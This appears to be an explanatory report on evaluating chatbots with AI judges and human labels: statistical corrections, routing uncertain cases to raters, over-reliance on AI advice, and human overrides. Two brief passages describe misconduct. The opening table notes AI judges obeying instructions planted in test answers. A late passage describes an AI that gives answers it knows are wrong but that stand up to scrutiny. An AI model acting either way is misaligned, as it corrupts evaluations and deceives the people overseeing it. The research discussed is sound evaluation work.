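| Obeying instructions hidden in an answer | AI judges | Not if most judges obey | Yes, by planting instructions in test answers |
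| Shared false beliefs | Human raters and AI judges | No | No |

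## How can a small set of human labels correct a model's errors?

An AI judge can mark every answer a chatbot gives, but the share it passes is usually a biased estimate of the share that are right. Paying people to mark every answer would cost too much. A developer can ask them to mark a few hundred of the answers the judge has marked, called the calibration set, and use the differences to correct the judge's overall pass rate. This correction does not show which of the judge's other verdicts are wrong, so it is more useful for evaluation than for monitoring, where each verdict matters.

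### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the chatbot is right half the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 450 of the 500 right ones and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, so its pass rate is 60%. In general,

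$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives the misclassification correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is correct. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges, using the calibration set to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

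Without the correction, this judge's pass rate is too high if fewer than 75% of a chatbot's answers are right, and too low if more than 75% are. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a new version is right 60% of the time instead of 50%, the pass rate rises only from 60% to 66%.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. It takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the calibration set:

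$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on all answers} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the calibration set}$$

Suppose people pass 100 of 200 calibration answers and the judge passes 120. The judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points higher than people's, so we subtract 10 points from its 60% to get an estimate of 50%. This is like subtracting a fixed number of points from a generous teacher's marks.

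Prediction-powered inference also works for scores, where the misclassification correction becomes unwieldy because a six-point scale has 30 error rates to estimate instead of two. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to search results, where people label single documents but the developer wants a score for the whole list.

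### When the mix of cases changes

Both methods work if the calibration set is a random sample of the answers under evaluation. If developers reuse old labels for a new chatbot to save money, each method depends on a different assumption. The misclassification correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For prediction-powered inference, the average difference between the human labels and the judge's must stay the same, and it usually changes when the share of right answers changes.

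The table applies the old calibration set from the example to three new chatbots.

| New chatbot | True rate | Judge's pass rate | Misclassification correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the old one | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Right more often | 80% | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Makes more convincing mistakes | 50% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

When the chatbot is right more often, prediction-powered inference still subtracts 10 points, even though the judge is no longer too generous. The misclassification correction gives the correct estimate. But if the chatbot's mistakes become more convincing and lower the judge's specificity from 0.7 to 0.5, both methods give wrong estimates.

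The misclassification correction can fail badly when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In the last row, the more convincing mistakes raise the pass rate by 10 points, and dividing by 0.6 turns that into an error of 17 points. With a denominator of 0.2, the error would be 50 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case where this reversed a comparison. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 49 points. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right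 answers from its wrong ones; the denominator was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

A form of prediction-powered inference with separate calibration labels for each model did put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system before reusing any labels. That check needs new labels for every system, so reusing labels saves less labeling work.

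### When the judge is not worth using

Developers who can collect a calibration set could also have people label a random sample and report the share that passes, without using the judge. This estimate is also unbiased, to the extent that the human labels are right, so the judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise.

For the misclassification correction, Lee and colleagues show that the judge has to be quite accurate. Suppose it is equally good on right and wrong answers, so that sensitivity and specificity are both q, and it can mark as many answers as the developer likes. With m human labels and a true rate of θ, the variances of the two estimates are approximately

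$$\text{human labels alone: } \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{corrected judge: } \frac{q(1-q)}{m\,(2q-1)^2}$$

Human labels alone are least precise when θ is one half, where their variance is 1/(4m), so this is the judge's best chance to help. The corrected judge is at least as precise there if

$$4q(1-q) \le (2q-1)^2$$

The left side equals 1 − (2q − 1)², so the condition becomes (2q − 1)² ≥ 1/2, or

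$$q \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.854$$

A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time cannot help, whatever the true rate. Even a judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If a chatbot is nearly always right, spending the whole budget on labelling a random sample is better.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. None met the general form of this condition, which allows sensitivity and specificity to differ, although the stronger judges came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Some of the judges' apparent errors on Chatbot Arena may be due to noise in the votes, since a judge cannot predict a user's arbitrary choice between two similar answers.

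However, the 85% threshold applies only to the misclassification correction, which uses human labels to measure the judge's error rates but ignores the share of calibration answers that people passed. If the calibration set is a random sample, that share estimates the true rate. Ignoring it lets the correction work when the share of right answers changes, but makes the correction less precise when the share stays the same.

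A tuned form of prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which answers people labelled:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human average} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's average on all answers} - \text{judge's average on the calibration set})$$

Suppose the judge passes 60% of all the answers but 64% of those in the calibration set. The calibration answers are probably a little better than usual, so the method lowers the human average by 4λ points. λ is close to 1 for a good judge and 0 for a useless one, in which case the human average doesn't change. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that if the calibration set is a random sample, no method can be more precise than this one for pass-or-fail labels in large samples.

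Their formulas give the following results for the judge in the example, with a true rate of 50% and unlimited AI verdicts.

| Method | Standard error with 200 human labels | Human labels needed for a 95% interval of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 384 |
| Misclassification correction | 4.6 points | 640 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 points | 292 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.8 points | 240 |

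Depending on the correction method, the same judge either wastes human labels or reduces the number needed by more than a third. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the misclassification correction needs only about 200 labels for an interval this narrow. But that example is unusually easy, because the judge passes 30% of answers and has a specificity of 0.7, which implies a true rate of zero.

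Tuning can still fail to help when labels are scarce. Chen and colleagues estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, treating a tenth of the votes as human labels and using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The tuned method's 90% intervals were about 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the misclassification correction. But the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points by the usual formula, without any judge. In half of the comparisons, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14, where 1 is no better than chance. A judge that weak adds almost no information, and estimating λ from so few labels adds noise.

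Correction can also do harm when the developer only needs to rank systems. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by how often users preferred them, and repeated the test 100 times with different calibration sets. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected ranking was never completely right, while the misclassification correction produced the right ranking 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the uncorrected ranking was right 86% of the time and the corrected one only 46%. GPT-4.1's biases had mostly left the order unchanged, so the correction mainly added noise. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration instead of 10%, the corrected ranking was right 75% of the time and the uncorrected one 61%.

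A developer should therefore rely on human labels alone when the judge does little better than chance on the answers in question, or when there are only a few dozen labels. The judge is most useful when its labels closely match human labels and there are thousands of answers for it to mark.

### How many answers people should label

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning the number of human labels in advance. Suppose n* human labels would be precise enough without a judge. If the judge marks N answers and its predictions correlate at ρ with the human labels, rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human labels needed:

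$$n = \frac{n^*(1 - \rho^2)}{1 - \rho^2\, n^*/N}$$

If n* is 200, ρ² is 0.7 and the judge marks 2,000 answers, people need to label 65. Having the judge mark more answers soon stops helping, because the number of human labels can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

A ρ² of 0.7 is hard to reach because it requires a correlation of 0.84, close to the best figures for A-level teachers' estimates. If the correlation were 0.58, the average in Kaufmann's review of teachers' judgments, people would have to label at least 133 answers instead of 60. The developer also has to estimate ρ from a small pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human labels.

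With very few labels, the estimates of a judge's error rates can be far off. If people identify only 20 wrong answers and the judge rejects 14 of them, its true specificity could easily be 0.6 or 0.8 rather than the estimated 0.7. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the error rates and the true rate together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence.

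### Choosing which answers to label

People should label a larger share of the answers whose human labels the judge predicts poorly. Kim considers 500 answers of each of two types, with ρ² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Matching the precision of 200 human labels used without a judge takes 33 labels of the first type and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. By the same formula, labelling both types at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is only 7%. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons is about 13%.

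The developer then has to weight the labels, because people labelled the two types of answer at different rates. Each label on a predictable answer represents about 15 answers, and each label on the harder type represents about 8. A simple average of the 94 labels would therefore give the harder type too much influence. The developer can calculate the weights only if the labelled answers were chosen at random with known probabilities, which isn't the case if reviewers pick answers that look suspicious.

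Developers sometimes want to know how closely an AI judge agrees with people. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other AI models to choose a representative set of answers for people to label. The method draws 20 random sets, measures how well the judge agrees with the other models on each, and picks the set where this agreement is closest to the agreement on all the answers. Compared with labeling a random set, this cut the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%.

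The method works only if the judge tends to disagree with other models on the same answers where it disagrees with people. Kohli's panel of nine judges gives some reason for caution, because language models often make the same mistakes. If all the models approve the same wrong answers, their agreement cannot help find a set with the right share of those mistakes.

What people label can also matter. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering a question. A good system answers correctly when the documents contain the information, and otherwise says that it does not know. Human labels of whether the documents contained the information were more useful for estimating how often a system behaves this way than labels of whether the final answer was right. A system can guess correctly, so the answer alone is weak evidence of whether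 it should have answered.

### Checking results as labels arrive

Many developers would prefer to keep buying labels until the result is clear, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the developer does not use the results to decide when to stop. A developer who checks after every label and stops as soon as one chatbot seems ahead will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid whenever the developer stops. As answers arrive, the method randomly selects some for human labeling, with a higher probability when the human label is hard to predict. These predictions improve as labels accumulate, and the method weights each label by the probability of requesting it.

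On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average for an interval 10 points wide, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. A developer who fixes the sample size in advance needs only about 384 human labels for a 95% interval of that width, so being able to stop at any time takes more than twice as many labels. The option to stop early is most valuable when an early answer could save a lot of money or prevent harm, for example if a chatbot already in use may be giving dangerous advice.

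### When the human labels are biased

None of these methods can remove a bias in the human labels. Suppose chatbots A and B are each right half the time, but the human raters can see which chatbot wrote each answer and are too lenient toward B. They grade A's answers accurately, but they pass all of B's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. B's human pass rate is therefore 60%, which is 10 points too high.

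Now suppose the AI judge does not see the names, and has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 for both chatbots. It passes 50% of each chatbot's answers, which happens to be the correct rate. But the judge's pass rate for B is 10 points lower than the raters', so prediction-powered inference wrongly raises B's rate to 60%.

The misclassification correction gives the same result. Of 100 answers from B, the raters pass 60, 50 right and 10 wrong. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', it passes 45 of those 50 and 1 of those 10. Its sensitivity therefore seems to be 46/60, or about 0.77, and its specificity still seems to be 0.9. The corrected rate is (0.5 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.77 + 0.9 − 1), or 60%.

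More labels make the problem harder to notice, because the confidence interval narrows around 60%. The interval measures only the uncertainty from labelling a limited number of answers. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human judgment as the standard, as does Kim, and Gao and colleagues estimate the average human label. Their methods estimate how people would have labelled all the answers, whether or not those labels would have been right.

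More detailed corrections have the same limit. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each of a judge's biases, such as favouring answers from its own model family, as overconfidence or underconfidence about some group of answers. Its method adjusts the judge's probabilities to match human preferences in many groups at once. If one of the groups is "answers from chatbot B", the judge will pick up the raters' leniency towards that chatbot.

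Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the gap between people's scores and an LLM judge's using features such as the length and tone of an answer. They use a few human labels to bring the judge's scores closer to people's. They point out that some of the gap may come from human biases. Closing it is reasonable for predicting what users will like, but not for finding out which answers are true.

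Even random mistakes by raters can bias a pass rate. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and raters mislabel a random 10% of answers, they will pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The errors don't cancel because there are more right answers to mark wrong than wrong answers to mark right. Taking the majority verdict of three independent raters raises the pass rate to about 78%, but it doesn't correct leniency that all three share.

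### Checking the human labels

The developer can use an outside standard to correct the raters in the same way as the judge. Suppose some of the questions have an answer key, and the developer uses them to find that the raters' sensitivity on B's answers is 1 and their specificity is 0.8. The misclassification correction then turns the raters' pass rate of 60% into (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/(1 + 0.8 − 1) = 50%. But raters may be more lenient on questions without a key, where mistakes are harder to spot, so applying the same error rates to those questions is risky.

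Blind labelling can prevent some biases without an answer key. If the developer hides the chatbots' names, the raters can't favour B because of its name. The developer can also estimate how much the names matter by having different raters label the same answers with and without names. Hiding names does not help if raters recognise B's style, or if they favour B because it sounds confident, since the tone is part of the answer. Blind raters can still share a false belief about the subject.

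Later outcomes can reveal reviewers' mistaken beliefs. Suppose an AI system writes fixes for software bugs, and human reviewers judge whether each fix will work. Three months later, the developer can see which fixes failed and calculate how often the reviewers approved fixes that worked (sensitivity) and rejected fixes that failed (specificity). The developer can use these rates to correct the reviewers' pass rate on newer fixes. The corrected pass rate is a better standard for correcting the AI judge.

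Such outcomes arrive late, though. Nobody sees how the rejected fixes would have turned out unless the developer tests a random sample of them, just as nobody saw how the defendants whom New York's judges kept in jail would have behaved if released.

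## Which cases should go to human raters, and what help should they get?

A developer who has both human raters and an AI judge should send the raters the cases they are more likely than the AI to get right, which is called routing. Ofqual's small-group rule in 2020 was a crude version of this because it gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes.

Suppose people judge a share s of the cases and the AI judges the rest. If people are right on a proportion h of their cases, and the AI would have been right on a proportion a of the same cases, then

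$$\text{accuracy with routing} = \text{accuracy of the AI alone} + s\,(h - a)$$

Human raters can improve the result even if the AI is more accurate overall, as long as they do better than the AI on the cases they receive.

Nobody knows in advance whether a person or the AI will be right about a particular case, so developers usually send people every case where the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy, so that the AI's mistakes are concentrated in its low-confidence cases. People must also make their errors on different cases. If they found the AI's hard cases just as hard, they would be no more accurate than the AI on those cases, and routing would gain nothing.

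### Routing 1,918 fact-checks

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Their AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61.

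The human raters were 475 paid online workers with no special skill in fact-checking, who gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. Taking the majority verdict raised the human figure to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same raters, which is still below the AI.)

The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, or about 169, and people were right on 71.3%, or about 200. Using the human verdicts therefore raised the total correct by about 30, from the AI's 1,682 on its own to about 1,712 out of 1,918, or 89.3%. The formula gives the same gain, since 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total and 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) is 1.6 points.

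At 5.5 ratings per sentence, each extra correct answer took about 50 human ratings. More than half of the AI's mistakes never reached a person. The AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences it was unsure of, and on about 125 of the other 1,638. Even perfect raters would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. Sending people more sentences would not have fixed this, because routing stopped helping once the threshold passed about 0.74.

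### What to show the raters

People checking difficult sentences might do better with the AI's help, even though it is less accurate than they are on those sentences. To test this, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. The last figure in the bottom row is derived from the others in that row.

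| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with selected evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotations were often useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

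Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and none did significantly better than the unaided group. When the verdict came with either a confidence score or the evidence and reasoning, raters were more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. The verdict alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Another group saw an AI-generated debate over whether the sentence was accurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, and the group that saw only search results scored 68.7%. Neither differed significantly from the unaided group, and raters may have ignored so much text.

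This over-reliance persisted even though the display warned raters in several places that the AI could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right, but raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still followed its mistakes.

The table also suggests that showing a single rater the AI's verdict is almost never the best option. If each column's accuracy stayed the same on other sentences, raters who saw the verdict and reasoning would beat raters who saw only evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would do better than a rater who saw its verdict.

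*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court rulings against defendants who had not responded. The AI was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who saw its recommendations caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. But routing removes the cases where following the AI is safe, so advice that helps across a whole workload can do harm on the cases people receive.

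People may also follow bad advice only partway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology readers moved their numerical estimates after seeing an AI's. By its figures, a reader who first estimated 40 and then saw an AI estimate of 60 would typically settle on about 46 if the AI's estimate was the less accurate of the two, and about 56 if it was the more accurate. This does not prove that readers recognised bad suggestions, because anyone who looked at the image again would tend to end up nearer to whichever estimate was closer to the truth.

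### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues next collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take majority verdicts, which were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. This brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters. However, people who had taken part before could join this round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A later round supports that explanation. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard ones they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier raters did with evidence. Routing cases to these practised raters gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, a difference too small to matter. These totals are not fully comparable with the earlier 91.3%, because each sentence had fewer ratings in this round.

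Showing practised raters everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Total accuracy fell to 88.9%, which erased more than half of the gain from routing. A developer should therefore keep an unaided group for comparison, since help that works for new raters may lower their accuracy a few months later.

### Confidence scores that rank cases correctly

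To route cases, a developer needs a confidence score that ranks them correctly by how likely the AI is to be right, but the score itself can be inaccurate. If an AI is always ten points too confident, the developer can raise the threshold by ten points and send people the same cases as with an accurate score.

This makes ordinary overconfidence less of a problem than it sounds. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, mostly from 2025, how sure they were of their answers. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. One test asked for a person's likely age at death and the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. On the hardest version, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. A threshold of 50% would still have sent most of these answers to human raters.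 But Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the question, so no threshold can make it useful for choosing cases.

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, to predict the rolls of three-sided dice from written descriptions. When the model had no information about a die, its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description revealed only that the die was weighted, average confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases. Sending people the low-confidence dice would have been no better than choosing dice at random.

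Developers can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Jain and colleagues measured agreement across repeated runs, which tracked accuracy fairly well. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead fitted a simple formula to a model's internal activity. This gave better-calibrated scores than either asking the model or running it repeatedly, with about a tenth of the computation.

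Some developers use a confidence threshold to discard cases instead of sending them to people. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human annotators 92.8% of the time when it gave its highest confidence score, but about as often as chance when it gave a 2 or 3 out of 5. Keeping only the confident verdicts would make the labels more reliable but leave mostly easy cases, so a system tested on them would look better than it is.

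### Learning which preferences to ask about

Developers can also train a router to decide which pairs of answers people should compare. *Hybrid Preferences*, an early example that Miranda and colleagues first released in 2024, uses human labels for selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest. More recent methods look for likely AI mistakes without relying on the AI's own confidence.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label every pair of answers, then trains a reward model on those labels. If the reward model scores the answer labeled better only slightly higher than the other, or no higher, the label does not fit the pattern of the others and may be wrong. People label some of these doubtful pairs, and the method automatically reverses the labels that contradict the pattern most strongly. It then retrains the reward model, giving the human labels extra weight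 and leaving out many of the doubtful AI labels, and repeats the process.

On a public collection of preferences between chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On summaries of online posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Correcting 6% of the labels can directly raise accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, so the rest of the gain must have come from the reward model applying what it learned from the corrections to similar pairs. The human labels were necessary, because five rounds of retraining without them left accuracy at about 75%. The choice of pairs also mattered. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs gained only about a sixteenth as much on the chatbot data.

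These figures measure agreement with human preferences, including any preference for pleasant falsehoods.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use stronger models to find a weaker model's mistakes. Let p be the small model's estimate of the chance that a particular person prefers answer 1, and let μ be the average estimate from three larger models. The expected squared error of the small model is then

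$$\text{score} = \mu\,(1 - p)^2 + (1 - \mu)\,p^2$$

People label the pairs with the highest scores. If the small model puts the chance at 95% for one pair and the larger models put it at 30%, the score is 0.63. If the small model puts the chance at 50% for another pair, the score is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. Routing by this score would choose the first pair, where the small model is confident but probably wrong, whereas routing by the small model's own uncertainty would choose the second.

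The researchers tested this on invented people with known preferences, using labels for 20% of the comparisons. In one collection, label quality rose from 81.9 to 90.4, where 100 is perfect. Routing by the small model's uncertainty reached 86.8, and random selection reached 85.5. Real people may be harder for the larger models to predict. If the larger models share the small model's mistake, the routing score will be low and nobody will check the label.

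### Stronger AI raters

Uncertain cases increasingly go to another AI instead of a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced an early version of this method, which starts with cheaper AI judges and moves to stronger ones when confidence is low. It accepts a verdict only when confidence is high enough to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while judging almost 80% of the cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea during training, where sending uncertain cases to the stronger judge worked much better than sending cases at random.

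*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, with GPT-6, a much stronger judge that costs about 277 times as much. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the remaining 1,106 of 4,850 items, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%. In a separate test on 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV passed 31% of the pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

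Jain and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably overstates the result a little. Li and colleagues set thresholds on separate cases. With about 100 labels, picking the threshold that looked best had about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring a safety margin for sampling error cut that risk to about 5%.

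Human raters may find less to correct as AI raters improve. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), human experts upheld 35 of the 40 answers in which an AI reading clinical trial documents was least confident. They also upheld all 24 answers in a random sample. If the experts saw the AI's answers first, over-reliance may have raised both figures. The random sample is also too small to be very reassuring, since an AI that was wrong 10% of the time would have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right.

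### Confident mistakes

Routing by confidence cannot catch the AI's confident mistakes, because those cases never reach anyone else. Li and colleagues found this problem when judges had to decide, without a reference text, whether long answers contained false claims. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

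Sending confident cases to another AI may not help either. JEV gave its highest possible confidence on 2,332 items and was wrong, by the official labels, on about 50 of them. GPT-6 made the same mistake on nearly all of those. Some of these were probably labeling errors. In one dataset, human reviewers checked 26 items that both models had "missed" and found that the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them.

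Accepting a label whenever a person and an AI agree on it has a similar weakness, because the two can share biases (*JABER*, 2026).

A blind check of a random sample of confident cases can reveal these mistakes, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of confident verdicts are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors about 13% of the time, and you need a sample of about 150 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

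Reviewing even a large sample fails if people cannot recognise the errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. People could not then use the AI's confidence to choose which cases to check, and they would approve the wrong answers they did see. An outside standard, such as a computer-checked proof, could still expose some of these errors.

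### Questions of value

Some questions, such as which of two replies is kinder, may have no correct answer to check a confidence score against. An AI's 90% confidence in one reply can still mean that about 90% of some group of people would choose it, but the developer has to decide which group.

Low confidence is also ambiguous on such questions. An AI might give each reply a 50% chance because people are evenly split, or because everyone agrees and the AI does not know which reply they prefer. Lail separates the two:

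$$\text{total uncertainty} = \text{expected disagreement among people} + \text{the AI's ignorance of their views}$$

One human label is enough when everyone agrees, but when people disagree, more labels only measure the disagreement more precisely. Lail tested whether to request labels based on a model's total uncertainty or only on the part that more labels could reduce, using 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Requesting labels where the reducible part was estimated to be greatest removed 83% more error than requesting them where total uncertainty was greatest. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked almost as well, so the test gives little support to the more complicated method.

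Jain and colleagues argue that people will always have an advantage in judging human preferences, because they are by definition more accurate about what they prefer. This is convincing when people report their own preferences, but less so when a paid rater guesses what a user would want, since an AI that knows more about the user might guess better.

The developer must also choose whose preferences to measure most carefully. Ding and colleagues doubled the importance of a randomly chosen tenth of their invented people. That group then received more than a third of the human labels, and the quality of its labels rose by 9 to 10 points, but average label quality across everyone fell. The trade-off was much smaller after training. In the two collections where the researchers compared different priorities, each measure of how well the trained models predicted preferences varied by no more than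 0.13 points.

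## Does it help when a person can overrule a model, or a test can overrule a person?

Most judges who overrule a bail algorithm make its decisions less accurate, but a test that can raise a teacher's recommendation seems to do more good than harm. In both arrangements, two assessors judge the same case and a rule determines whose judgment stands, whereas routing gives each case to only one assessor.

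When a decision has only two possible answers, overruling a model means replacing its answer with the opposite one. If a person overrules a share v of the model's decisions, and the model was wrong in a proportion w of those cases, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = v\,(2w - 1)$$

The person therefore has to be right in more than half of the overrides. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time. Someone who overrules it 100 times at random will correct about 10 mistakes and create about 90. To break even, they have to find cases where the model is five times as likely as usual to be wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time, they have to find cases where it is 25 times as likely to be wrong, so a veto gets harder to use well as the model improves. (The threshold is lower when one kind of mistake matters more. A reviewer who blocks dangerous actions can afford many false alarms for each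 disaster prevented.)

Experiments on people working with AI fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This comparison is demanding because the combination can fall short even when the AI's help improves the person's work. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time alone might reach 76% with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time alone.

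People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are better than an AI at a task can probably recognise more of its mistakes. MIT Sloan also reports more promising results for creating content than for making decisions. The experiments used systems that are now several years old, so the average is weak evidence about current models. But if the pattern holds, giving a person the last word will lower accuracy on more decisions as AI improves.

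### Judges who depart from the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real overrides by judges in a US city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, and could ignore it. The researchers developed quasi-experimental methods to account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

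Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that these judges are less likely to overreact to striking events and more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacks, which is close to Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg.

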